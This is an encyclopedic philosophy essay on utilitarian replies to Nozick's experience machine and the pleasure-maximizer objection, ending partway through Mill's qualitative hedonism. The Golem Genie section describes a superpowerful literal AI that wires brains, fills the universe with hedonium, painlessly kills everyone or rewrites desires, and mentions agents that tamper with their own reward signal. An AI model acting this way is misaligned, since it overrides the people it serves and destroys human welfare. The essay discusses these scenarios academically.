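# Utilitarian replies to the wireheading and pleasure-maximizer objections

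## The objection and what it assumes

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. Welfare, or well-being, is how good a life is for the one who lives it. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) also held that welfare consists of pleasure and freedom from pain. Together, these two claims seem to imply that an agent with enough power over brains and matter ought to wire everyone for permanent bliss, or replace people with minds that do nothing but feel pleasure. Most people recoil from that conclusion, and many philosophers think that it, or simpler cases like it, refutes the theory. Utilitarians have several replies, not all of which are compatible.

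### Utilitarianism and the theories of welfare

Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, breaks classical utilitarianism into separate claims. Consequentialism is the claim that our fundamental obligation is to make the world as good as we can. Welfarism is the claim that the world improves just when the creatures in it become better off. Hedonism adds that creatures become better off just when they get a greater balance of pleasure over pain. A person can drop hedonism, keep consequentialism and welfarism, and still be a utilitarian. Utilitarians have long recognized this option. J. J. C. Smart's outline of utilitarian ethics, which opens Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against*, includes a section titled "Hedonistic and non-hedonistic utilitarianism".

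A theory of welfare is an account of what benefits a person in itself, not just as a means, as money does. This is narrower than an account of what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three families in 1984, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* notes that his sorting is now standard.

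Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Bentham measured both by duration and intensity, so the best life has the largest balance of pleasure over pain. Philosophers disagree about what pleasure is. Eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo do not obviously share a feeling, so some philosophers define a pleasure as an experience that the subject wants to continue. The disagreement matters in practice when someone has to program a definition of pleasure into a machine.

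On the preference theory, also called the desire theory, welfare is the satisfaction of a person's preferences, either those she has or those she would have with better information. A preference is satisfied when what she wants actually happens. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not get what she wants by coming to believe that she has written one. On objective-list theories, several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. These lists usually include pleasure too.

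Of these theories, only hedonism makes the best possible life depend solely on how that life feels, so the objection directly targets only hedonism. *The Experience Machine*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws the boundary slightly wider, counting as a target any theory on which nothing can benefit or harm us without affecting our consciousness. That includes an unusual preference theory on which it is enough to *believe* that one has got what one wanted.

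### Nozick's experience machine

The standard case against hedonism comes from "The Experience Machine", a few paragraphs in the philosopher Robert Nozick's book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines that neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose the experiences from a large library, and once inside, you believe they are real. Other people can plug in too, so you don't need to stay outside to look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

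Nozick expected readers to refuse, and he gave three reasons. First, we want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone long in the tank is brave, kind or witty. Third, the machine limits us to a reality that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper. He then imagined other machines to fix these problems. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. Neither satisfied him, and he was most disturbed that such machines live our lives for us.

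Nozick returned to the experience machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), with changes meant to block evasions. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy now run the machines, you forget having entered, and a random device can supply uncertainty if you want it. The 1974 version already asks about plugging in for life. Its two years are only the length of each programme, after which you come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next one. The Internet Encyclopedia entry is therefore not quite right to give the length of the stay as the main difference, with two years in 1974 and a lifetime in 1989.

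A more important change concerns what the case is supposed to prove. In 1974 Nozick wrote about what "matters to us", which could be a remark about human psychology. Fred Feldman, in *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), suggests that the passage is a kind of Rorschach test in which different readers find different arguments. In 1989 Nozick asked explicitly about value: whether a life on the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, accordingly reduces the argument to two premises: plugging in would not be best for one, and hedonism entails that it would be. It follows that hedonism is false. On Bramble's reading, the question "would you plug in?" serves only to bring out the judgment that plugging in would not be best. Someone may refuse out of squeamishness about electrodes without weakening the argument, provided that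 she still judges plugging in not to be best for her when she sets the squeamishness aside.

The same judgment applies in cases without a tank. Nozick also described a man who takes pride in his work and family and never finds out that his critics snicker at him, his wife deceives him and his children detest him. Few people would want such a life for their own children, however pleasant it felt.

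Nozick held that contact with reality is good for us whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is good, so he did not intend his argument to support preference theories. Bramble adds that when somebody says she would happily plug in, we tend to think she is making a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that bases her good on her preferences. This difficulty is secondary, however, because most people do want things outside their own heads, and for them preference theories support Nozick's verdict on plugging in.

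So far, the objection doesn't bear on utilitarianism as a guide to action, because the machine offers you your own greatest pleasure and a utilitarian aims at everyone's. The Internet Encyclopedia entry notes that a hedonistic utilitarian should normally stay out, since someone outside may persuade two others to plug in, and two blissful lives outweigh one. To use the thought experiment against utilitarianism, a critic needs an agent that can affect everyone at once.

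### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm wrote *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They ask the reader to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie. It will return in fifty years, and you must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe, forever and without exception. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states to it. Muehlhauser and Helm call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some tales does exactly what its master says.

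The genie is dangerous because of two properties, superpower and literalness. Its superpower lets it reshape matter on any scale, so it reaches its goals by efficient methods that no human would expect. Its literalness means that it acts only on precise specifications, without the common sense a human servant would use to guess what you meant. The genie stands in for what Muehlhauser and Helm call a machine superoptimizer, a system, not necessarily conscious, that is very good at achieving whatever goals it has in a wide variety of environments. They avoid the word "intelligence" because people associate it with honesty and modesty, which a system can lack and still be good at achieving its goals.

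A machine given pleasure as its goal would act differently depending on how the goal is worded. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that if "pleasure" is left undefined, the machine might fill its surroundings with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the single most pleasurable experience. They offer this as an example and say that nobody can predict the exact result.

Next they consider one account from neuroscience, which defines pleasure as a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine told to maximize human pleasure in this sense could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to put the maximum gloss on everything that people feel, which comes close to plugging everyone into Nozick's experience machine. Or it might use fewer resources by rebuilding our brains so that the gloss attaches to one experience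 that is easy to provide, such as lying motionless on the ground.

A broader definition counts anything that functions as a reward signal as pleasure, whether in a brain's dopamine system or a digital mind's circuits. The machine could then produce trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal at its maximum value. Humans have no special place in this outcome or in the universe of blissful loops, and they survive under the "gloss" definition only because humans are part of that definition.

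Muehlhauser and Helm infer from our dislike of these worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value. They conclude only that nobody has yet found a moral theory whose enforcement everywhere would give us a universe we want, and they stay out of the debate over whether counterexamples can refute a moral theory. They also criticize goals besides hedonism. They think a machine with the goal of minimizing human suffering would painlessly kill everyone, and one with the goal of satisfying human desires might rewrite those desires.

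Their main concern is danger, and a post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) lays out the reasoning. An entity far more powerful than we are, with goals that undermine ours, would probably bring doom on us. A superintelligent AI would probably be such an entity, so if anyone builds one, doom is likely. A convinced hedonist can accept every step, because a world that is a disaster *for us* might not be worse overall than the present one. To refute hedonistic utilitarianism, a critic has to show that it would be worse.

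Readers from computer science may know the word "wireheading" in another sense. Wireheading of people means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the brain, without the activities that normally cause it. In reward tampering, an artificial agent whose only goal is a high reward signal interferes with that signal, so that it no longer has to do its task. Muehlhauser and Helm mention such agents in a footnote, where they use "wirehead" for what the agent does to its own reward function, and then set them aside. The machine in their examples has a goal that concerns the state of the world. When it fills its surroundings with minds at maximum reward, it is pursuing that goal, not tampering with its own signal.

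### What a reader may be reacting to

The scenarios provoke much the same disgust, but they differ in morally important ways, and evidence about one need not carry over to another.

The first case is a person's refusal to enter the machine herself, which should be a judgment about her own good. In practice, she may refuse because she worries that the device will break or that her children need her. Nozick's stipulations are meant to exclude such reasons, and the refusal that remains without them bears on hedonism. Surveys find that most people decline his original offer, though the proportion changes considerably with the wording.

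An agent that wires people without asking them raises the separate issue of consent. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes a 2012 *New Yorker* article in which Gary Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer that consigns us all to a dopamine drip in order to maximize human pleasure. Much of the horror here may come from the drip being forced on us. One can test this by supposing that everyone has asked for it. If the horror disappears, it was about the lack of consent and doesn't count against hedonism, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is surely right that a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications by itself. A hedonist about welfare can consistently hold that nobody should force pleasure on anyone else, but she would then be giving up the duty to maximize, and with it utilitarianism.

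Replacement by hedonium is worse still. Hedonium is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources, with no other function, as in the universe of blissful loops. A genie that harvests all available resources leaves people nothing to live on, so one may simply be reacting to everyone's death. One may also doubt that the pleasure of new minds can make up for the loss of existing ones, but that doubt concerns adding up welfare across different beings and would arise on any theory of what welfare is. Nozick's reasons apply only in part, since a looping mind has no friends whose affection could be fake and gave up no earlier life to enter its loop. If its existence still seems worthless, the explanation must be something the mind lacks rather than deception.

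Lastly, the agent may be maximizing the wrong quantity. A very large number in a reward circuit is not obviously a pleasure, and someone who shudders at trillions of such circuits may be thinking that nobody there is enjoying anything, which a good hedonist would think too. Even if the quantity is happiness, the total may be the wrong thing to maximize. Nozick remarked in 1989 that most of us would prefer a life of increasing happiness to one of decline, even if both contained the same total. If he is right, an agent that looks only at totals ignores something that matters even to people who care only about happiness.

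### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in hand, the objection to hedonistic utilitarianism can take a form in which each step is open to inspection:

1. Only pleasure is good for anyone in itself, and only pain is bad.
2. The best world that an agent can produce is the one with the greatest total welfare, and the agent ought to produce it.
3. For a powerful enough agent, the world with the greatest total of pleasure is one of wired brains or hedonium.
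4. Such a world is not the best that the agent could produce.

The first three premises entail that the world of wired brains or hedonium is the best, which contradicts the fourth, so at least one of the four is false. Critics keep the fourth and usually reject hedonism, but the contradiction alone does not show which premise is false.

Like the critics, preference theorists and objective-list theorists reject premise 1. They agree that the world in question is not best, and can allow that it would contain more pleasure than any other. But they still need to show that a version of premise 3 does not hold for satisfied preferences or the items on an objective list. Muehlhauser and Helm's example of a machine that rewrites desires shows why this is a particular worry for preference theorists.

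John Stuart Mill, Bentham's successor, held that pleasures differ in value by kind as well as by amount. This position, qualitative hedonism, keeps the claim that only pleasure is good but challenges premise 3. If a "greatest total" has to reflect the quality of pleasures, a universe of minimal minds repeating one sensation may fall far short of it. Critics have long suspected that Mill gives up premise 1 without admitting it.

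Another reply is to reject premise 3 more bluntly, by saying that the genie maximizes a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about, such as activity in certain brain regions or the number in a circuit. On this view, the resulting world is as bad as it looks, because it does not contain the most welfare. Anyone can give this reply, hedonist or not, but it is the only one that lets a follower of Bentham share the common reaction without changing his theory of welfare.

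Utilitarians cannot reject premise 2 without giving up utilitarianism, so a reader whose real objection is about consent will find none of these replies relevant.

The remaining option is to deny premise 4. A hedonist who does so accepts that pleasure is the only good, that we ought to maximize it, and that the result would be wired brains or hedonium. She concludes that such a world would be best, however it strikes us. Her case depends on how much support premise 4 has. Most people care about reality, but this does not entail that reality is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia entry therefore presents the strongest argument from the experience machine as an inference to the best explanation, according to which so many people value contact with reality for its own sake because it is in fact valuable. That inference succeeds only if no competing explanation is better, and the hedonist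 believes she has a better one.

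## The reply that the intuition is a bias

Hedonists who think the blissful world is best must explain why nearly everyone finds it dreadful. They do so with a debunking explanation, which accounts for why people hold a judgment without assuming that the judgment is true. For example, if a man became certain that a horse would win only after he bet on it, his certainty is not a reason to expect a win, though the horse may still win.

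According to the argument against Nozick, people judge that a life of artificial bliss is not the best life for the person living it because of something that would have led them to the same judgment even if that life were the best. The judgment is therefore no evidence against hedonism unless something else supports it. It could still be correct, so the hedonist needs a separate argument to show that her own theory is true.

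Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, first argues that "matters" is ambiguous in Nozick's argument. Whether it rains today may matter to someone even though her welfare does not depend on the weather. Nozick needs a premise that links what people want to what is good for them, and Silverstein doubts that any such link holds without exception. He imagines that tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave them. The smokers neglect everything else and get no enjoyment from smoking, yet they refuse a cure because they want to smoke for its own sake. Few of us would conclude that smoking makes their lives go well.

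Bramble's two-premise version of the argument doesn't need this link because it starts from a judgment about welfare, not from a desire. The debunker must therefore discredit the judgment itself, and has four explanations to choose from.

### Attachment to the way things are

Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the present one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews the evidence for it. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar and then let them swap, and about 90 percent kept what they had. In another, two groups of California electricity customers, one used to reliable service and the other to cheaper, less reliable service, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the first group, 60.2 percent chose the combination they already had and 5.7 percent chose the second group's. In the second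 group, nearly the same shares chose their own combination and the first group's.

In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed testing for this bias in Nozick's case by asking people whether they would get off an experience machine they were already on. The choice is still between pleasure and reality, so a person who refuses to plug in because she values reality more should be willing to unplug. When Felipe De Brigard later asked students a similar question, far fewer chose reality than in the original case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia entry, status quo bias is the best explanation.

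In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) tells a more detailed story called the Trip to Reality. At a conference you learn that your whole life has been on a machine. You take a pill that brings you out, and find a world much like the one you knew but a little duller. Nearly all your friends and relatives are on machines or never existed, and your real father is not the person you know as Dad. You may stay, or go back and forget you ever left. Weijers reports that many more people choose the machine here than in Nozick's version.

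However, the story changes more than the starting point. Someone who values real friendships has hardly any whichever option she chooses, so the choice no longer tests how much she values them. She may also be attached to her particular life, which isn't obviously irrational. Bostrom and Ord concede that the students with mugs may simply have grown fond of them, so they restrict their claim to ethical judgments, which a liking for the familiar doesn't justify. A judgment about what is best *for someone* falls between a preference like the students' and an ethical judgment, since her attachments may well affect how her life goes.

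Weijers describes his comparison as an instance of Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, but that test works differently. Their example is a safe method of raising human intelligence, which many people think would have bad results overall. Bostrom and Ord then ask whether lowering intelligence would have good results. Most opponents will say no, which commits them to the view that intelligence is now at a local optimum, a level from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. Only a few of the values that a quantity can take are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one. The burden of proof therefore shifts to those who oppose both changes. If they can't explain why the present level is best, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

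Someone who opposes change in either direction can sometimes justify the current level. Evolution may have tuned the quantity, as it probably tuned the ratio of heart size to body size. Or the change may do more harm than good. If everyone grew four inches taller, clothes and buildings would no longer fit, for no obvious benefit. To deal with such replies, Bostrom and Ord add a *double* reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and we use a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless we intervene. Nobody would want to put the poison back. But then we have accepted higher intelligence despite its drawbacks and risks, and it is hard to see why we should have refused the therapy if there had never been a poison.

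Kolber and Weijers change which of the two options is the status quo, whereas Bostrom and Ord's test keeps the status quo and reverses the direction of the change. For the machine, they would ask whether we should give up some pleasure for *more* contact with reality than we have now, say by losing our comforting illusions about our talents. A critic of the machine can pass this test by answering yes. Bostrom and Ord add in a note that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one, and the move from an ordinary life to a tank is about as large as a change can be. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognized.

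The double test is more persuasive for smaller proposals. If an illness threatened to dull everyone's pleasures and a permanent treatment could offset it, we would use the treatment. Once the illness had passed, few people would want it back just to return their pleasures to their earlier level. This is a good argument for raising people's ordinary mood, but someone can accept it and still refuse the machine.

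### Readers who change the story

Another explanation is that people judge a different case from the one they read. Weijers describes an intuition as the product of fast, unconscious matching, in which the brain compares a new situation with remembered ones and predicts how it will turn out. A sparse and fantastic story calls up the nearest real experiences, along with features that its author left out or excluded. For example, every machine a reader has known breaks down eventually, so she may accept that the one in the story never will and still feel uneasy. Because the matching is unconscious, she can't find the cause of her unease by introspection.

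The Internet Encyclopedia entry treats two philosophers' objections as refusals to accept the terms of the thought experiment. Bramble doubted that the machine could supply the pleasures of love and friendship, because the artificial intelligence of the time was so poor at language and facial expression. Christopher Belshaw argued that an ordinary person would find it odd to seem to rival Proust, so the machine would have to alter her mind too much for her to remain the same person. Nozick made explicit in 1989 that the machine supplies the felt pleasures of loving and being loved. Other people give answers such as "I have responsibilities to others". In surveys, a sizeable share of those who refuse the machine show signs of failing to accept the terms in some such way.

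This diagnosis is easy to overuse. In a later survey, Weijers counted the answer that the machine seems "unnatural" as a sign of an overactive imagination. But artificiality is one of Nozick's main reasons for refusing, as the Internet Encyclopedia entry points out, so we can't dismiss that answer as a misreading.

Silverstein defends hedonism, but he does not rely on this explanation either. Readers who fear a malfunction can imagine trying the machine first, and those who fear boredom can imagine that it adds enough misery to give the pleasures some flavour. He thinks most people would still refuse. He also considers the suggestion that we refuse only because the moments before the switch would be horrible. He replies that if we cared only about our experiences, a few bad moments would not outweigh a lifetime of bliss, and that the horror itself shows we care about something else. The Internet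 Encyclopedia entry casts some doubt on this reply, since people do put off going to the dentist to avoid a few bad moments. Some people may refuse the machine for the same reason, but nobody has shown that most do.

### Where the attachment to reality comes from

Silverstein's own explanation allows that the reader fully understands the case. He takes a theory of how we acquire desires from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. A desire grows stronger when acting on it brings happiness and weaker when acting on it brings unhappiness. After enough repetition, a person wants the thing for its own sake. Someone who took up philosophy because she enjoyed it may continue, at least for a while, after she stops enjoying it.

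Silverstein adds what Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, called the fundamental paradox of hedonism: people who aim only at their own pleasure tend to get less of it than people who are absorbed in something else. Experience therefore weakens the single-minded desire for happiness and strengthens desires for friendship, autonomy and truth. We come to want contact with reality because deception has so often ended in suffering. The experience machine is a rare case in which deception never hurts and the direct pursuit of happiness succeeds, and our past has not prepared us for it. On this account, a hedonist should expect us to refuse the machine, because we are following desires that have generally served our happiness.

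The Internet Encyclopedia entry objects that this argument depends on psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately seek only pleasure, and that refusing the machine is a counterexample to that theory. But Silverstein grants that we want many things for their own sake, and his claim is only about how we came to want them.

A better objection applies to Silverstein's further conclusion that happiness is the only thing good in itself. He says this is the most plausible explanation of why all our desires can be traced back to happiness. The same reasoning would imply that leaving descendants is the only thing good in itself, because natural selection shaped all our desires, and nobody believes that. As Bostrom and Ord point out in another context, what evolution selects for need not coincide with what makes our lives go well, and the same is true of whatever conditions us. If Silverstein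 is right about psychology, he has weakened the evidence for the value of reality, but he has not provided evidence for hedonism.

A decade later, Sharon Hewitt drew the more cautious conclusion that we can't treat our judgments about thought experiments directly as evidence of what has value in itself. She argued that these judgments are pre-reflective and that reflecting on them may not reveal where they came from. Applied consistently, this standard would count against any unexamined judgment about value, including the judgment that pleasure is good.

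Other hedonists look for the origin of the attachment in evolution and social life. Roger Crisp suggested in 2006 that our esteem for accomplishment may come from our ancestors, who did better if they strove and admired those who succeeded. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in their 2014 book on Sidgwick's ethics, use evolutionary debunking in their general defence of utilitarianism. Sidgwick had observed that common sense praises things like knowledge and virtue roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. A community has good reason to teach its children that honesty and achievement are good in themselves, since people who believe this are more dependable than those who calculate the consequences.

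A belief can be useful because it is true, as when an animal survives by knowing where food is. To debunk our attachment to reality, the hedonist therefore has to show that this attachment would have been useful even if reality had no value in itself. She has a strong case, because a person with false beliefs about predators or her neighbours' intentions will come to harm whether or not truth is part of her welfare. Unlike the previous explanation, this one does not depend on anybody having misread the story. But this explanation faces a difficulty, because natural selection also gave us our high opinion of pleasure.

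### Why the judgment about pleasure is supposed to escape

A creature that felt pleasure in eating and sex but saw no reason to pursue it would have left few descendants. Selection would have made us judge pleasure good whether or not it is, so it seems the debunker must give up this judgment along with the others.

The usual answer is that we do not need to rely on evolved opinion here, because we are directly acquainted with pleasure and can observe that it is good. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Introspective hedonism* defines the view as the claim that introspection can give us direct knowledge of the intrinsic value of hedonic experience. Hewitt defends such a view in *The Feeling of Value* (2016, published under the name Sharon Hewitt Rawlette) and traces our concept of goodness to the felt quality of pleasant experience.

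Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, develops the idea into an argument about reliability. A way of forming beliefs is reliable to the degree that those beliefs are true. Sinhababu argues that phenomenal introspection, or attending to what an experience is like, is reliable about non-moral matters, such as whether a sound is loud, and that when we attend to pleasure in the same way, we find that it is good. He compares this step to Galileo's use of the telescope. People had reason to trust the telescope about the moons of Jupiter because it was accurate about distant things on earth. He then argues that no other source of basic moral beliefs is reliable, and concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

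Sinhababu's case against the other sources relies partly on evolution and partly on disagreement. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, he recalls the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with the suitors. The poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Many societies have also approved of slavery and genocide. When people disagree this widely about an objective matter, he argues, a great many of them must be wrong, so whatever process produces most moral beliefs must be unreliable. He adds that agreement on a few points is little comfort, because it often has an ordinary explanation. For instance, most cultures may teach that one should provide for one's elderly parents because parents have a large say in moral education.

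Sinhababu's argument has the right form, since independent evidence that a process is reliable can defend a belief against debunking. But introspection has probably not been tested on anything like value. A telescope tested on distant ships can be trusted about Jupiter's moons because they differ from the ships in being farther away, whereas goodness is not just another quality of sound or colour. Someone who attends to a pleasure finds that it feels a certain way and that she likes it. Whether the feeling is worth having, in a sense that gives everyone a reason to promote it, seems to be a separate question.

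In *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point against those who think value is a non-natural property over and above the feeling. They must explain how we could know about such a property, and acquaintance with the feeling doesn't explain this. Sinhababu escapes this objection because he holds that pleasure and goodness are the same thing, just as water is H₂O. But introspection doesn't show that they are the same. He infers it on grounds of simplicity, after arguing that no reliable process supports belief in any other good.

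Even if introspection shows that pleasure is good, concluding that only pleasure is good requires further argument. Sinhababu himself says that introspection yields only beliefs about experience, so it could not show that friendship or knowledge is good even if they are. Its failure to reveal other goods is therefore not evidence that there are none. His two papers differ on how much follows. *The epistemic argument for hedonism* proposes that we doubt other moral facts rather than reject them. The stronger conclusion, that pleasure is probably the only good, treats a lack of evidence for other goods as evidence against them. That may be reasonable for someone who already thinks each of them unlikely, but few people do.

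In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble also supports hedonism with the "experience requirement", the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how the being's experiences feel. This principle alone would rule out contact with reality as a benefit in itself, but not experiences that are good for reasons other than their pleasantness. Critics of hedonism also claim to have a counterexample to the requirement.

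### Two lives that feel the same

In 1994 Shelly Kagan compared two businessmen with the same happy experiences. The first man's family loves him and his colleagues respect him, while the second is in the position of Nozick's deceived husband. Crisp's 2006 version compares a person who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and loves other people with someone who has identical experiences on an experience machine. Eden Lin argued in 2016 that one should use the machine to compare lives like these, because they differ only in their relation to reality.

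If hedonism is true, two lives that are identical in experience contain the same welfare. A critic can therefore refute hedonism with a single pair of such lives in which one is even slightly better for the person who lives it. Nobody has to leave a familiar life, so status quo bias should have little effect on the judgment. Fears about malfunction are also irrelevant, because the description specifies every experience in both lives. The critic no longer has to show that reality is worth more than the pleasure given up for it.

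De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that we are making a moral comparison without noticing it. The real novelist and scientist has a morally better life than her double on the machine because only she gives something to the world. Silverstein extends the point to other kinds of value, arguing that a life on the machine may be unattractive to look at and may fail to develop what is central to human nature without being any worse *for* the person who lives it. James Griffin insisted that he preferred reality because it would make his life better for him, and Silverstein answers that nobody can separate these kinds of value well enough to be so confident.

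We can test the moral explanation by changing the example. Suppose Kagan's two businessmen run equally useful firms and are equally kind, so that neither contributes more. The second man's family still wrongs him, and our indignation at them may affect the comparison. So suppose also that his wife and children are not to blame, because an illness leaves them unable to love anyone and they behave affectionately out of habit. Many people would still rather have the first man's life, and would say they want it for their own sake. Silverstein can reply that some third kind of value is interfering. But he can say this about any case, so his reply gives the hedonist no reason to expect the judgment to disappear if we could isolate it.

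The other answer is the "freebie problem". Nobody should be completely certain of hedonism. Suppose a person gives some small probability *p* to the theory that contact with reality adds an amount *r* to her welfare, and is otherwise sure that it adds nothing. The two lives contain the same pleasure, so choosing the real one gives her an expected gain of *p* times *r* without giving up any pleasure. She should choose it even if *p* is one in a million. Her choice therefore shows only that she isn't certain of hedonism. This problem is especially serious for a survey that doesn't let people call the two lives equal.

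The Internet Encyclopedia entry infers that a good thought experiment has to make people give up a significant amount of pleasure for reality. That is right if the aim is to measure how much they value reality. But Lin's argument is about which life is better, while the freebie problem is about which life to choose. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that reality has value should choose the real life, but can still say that the two lives are almost certainly equally good. Many people instead say confidently that the deceived man is worse off, and the freebie problem does not explain their confidence.

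The hedonist can still explain our attachment to reality by its origins, since people who have learned that deception hurts may keep thinking it bad even where it does no harm. She can also ask, with D. W. Haslett (quoted by Silverstein), how something that doesn't affect our experiences could make us worse off. Her critics will reply that the businessman's case is an example. Neither side's argument here should persuade the other, though the hedonist has shown that one can hold her position without being confused.

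### From the machine to hedonium

Suppose the debunking succeeds completely and the reaction to Nozick's machine is no evidence. The intuition then gives a person no reason to think that plugging in would be bad for her. Silverstein accepts this and says that our lives would be better for us on the machine. But a utilitarian needs several further claims, which Silverstein's argument does not provide, to recommend either hedonium or imposing bliss on everyone.

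The hedonist also needs the positive claim that nothing besides pleasure is good, which debunking alone doesn't supply. She must also claim that pleasures in separate minds add up, so that trillions of tiny ones can exceed any human life. Introspection can't support this, since nobody experiences a total across minds. To justify imposing bliss on people, she must also claim that consent matters only through its effects on pleasure. Two further questions are whether happier beings may replace existing ones and how someone unsure of hedonism should hedge between moral theories. The freebie reasoning already suggests that this uncertainty will weaken her case somewhat. If there is even a modest chance that friendship and knowledge are good in themselves, filling the universe with hedonium risks permanently eliminating those goods. Bostrom and Ord list this sort of risk among the legitimate reasons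 for keeping the status quo, provided that the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

The reaction to hedonium needs a separate debunking explanation, since deception has little to do with it. In 2021 the philosopher Inglis asked people about a future in which every sentient being is on a machine that supplies a constant drug-like high but no virtual world, and very few thought it a good future. The Internet Encyclopedia entry suggests that they may have imagined boredom or something disgusting, or may have been making a moral judgment. These suspicions are reasonable but so far unconfirmed.

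Silverstein's last argument becomes weaker at this scale too. He follows R. M. Hare in holding that our intuitions exist to deal with ordinary cases and are no guide to fantastic ones. Hare saw nothing paradoxical in our keeping such intuitions, because the fantastic cases are imaginary and nobody will have to decide them in practice. An agent that can rebuild the world would have to decide them. And if unfamiliarity disqualifies our judgments, it should also disqualify the hedonist's confidence that a minimal mind in a loop has a pleasure as good as ours. (An agent that could recondition our desires might make the horror go away, but whether that would count in its favour is a separate matter.)

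Some people accept the conclusion anyway. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, a hedonistic utilitarian, has defended a closely related conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of people with excellent lives. Accepting such conclusions is consistent, but the support for them comes from the theory as a whole, so it is only as strong as the arguments that pleasure is the only good and that we ought to maximize it.

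David Pearce, a British philosopher, agrees about the importance of feeling but wants a different future. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life and to raise the ordinary level of happiness far above today's. Pain and pleasure would be replaced by what he calls gradients of bliss. A person would still feel better or worse depending on what happened to her, but even her worst moments would be wonderful by present standards. She could keep her friends, her projects and her critical judgment, all of which a permanently wired brain would lose. Pearce points to people with unusually high natural moods, many of whom are active and curious, as evidence that happiness and responsiveness can go together.

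Most of the objections to the machine don't apply to this proposal, and the double reversal test supports it. But a pleasure maximizer would not stop there. Every dip below the peak is lost pleasure, so once the system could run without human activity, a maximizer would remove the dips and then the people. Pearce can stop because he is a negative utilitarian, whose overriding aim is to eliminate suffering. Once no suffering is left, that aim doesn't require making a happy world happier. A classical utilitarian who prefers Pearce's future to hedonium has to explain what the varied lives contain that the greater total of pleasure lacks.

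## Mill's reply: some pleasures are better in kind

Mill faced an early version of this question. Thomas Carlyle had called utilitarianism a pig philosophy, and other critics agreed that a theory with no higher end than pleasure was fit only for swine. Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. If he was right, a classical utilitarian can explain why Pearce's varied lives, which contain better pleasures, are better than a larger total of simple bliss.

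### What Mill wrote

Mill starts with the ancient Epicureans' answer to the same insult. They replied that their accusers degrade human nature by assuming that people can enjoy only what pigs enjoy. People also have the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling. Earlier utilitarians had ranked these above bodily pleasures mainly because they last longer, cost less and are safer. Mill agrees, but he calls these advantages circumstantial, and a device that supplied safe, free and permanent bodily pleasure would remove them all. He therefore argues, on what he calls higher ground, that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable by their nature.

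To find out which of two pleasures is better, Mill would ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable. If they prefer it even when it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other that "their nature is capable of", Mill says we may credit it with a superiority in quality that makes quantity "of small account". Where the judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill adds that we have no other way to compare quantities either, since only someone who has felt two pains can say which is sharper.

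Mill is sure that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if persuaded that the fool is more satisfied with his lot. He denies that refusing means giving up happiness, because happiness differs from contentment, and a being with small capacities is easily contented. He therefore concludes that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". If the fool disagrees, Mill says, it is because the fool knows only his own side of the question.

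Crisp (1997), in a guidebook to Mill's essay, treats the judges' preference for a pleasure as evidence that it is better, not as what makes it better. Someone's report that a pain is intense is likewise evidence of its intensity, and can be mistaken, so the judges can be wrong too. Alan Ryan doubted that a philosopher who is only a half-hearted sensualist can judge a life of debauchery. Crisp answers that many philosophers he knows appreciate physical pleasures perfectly well.

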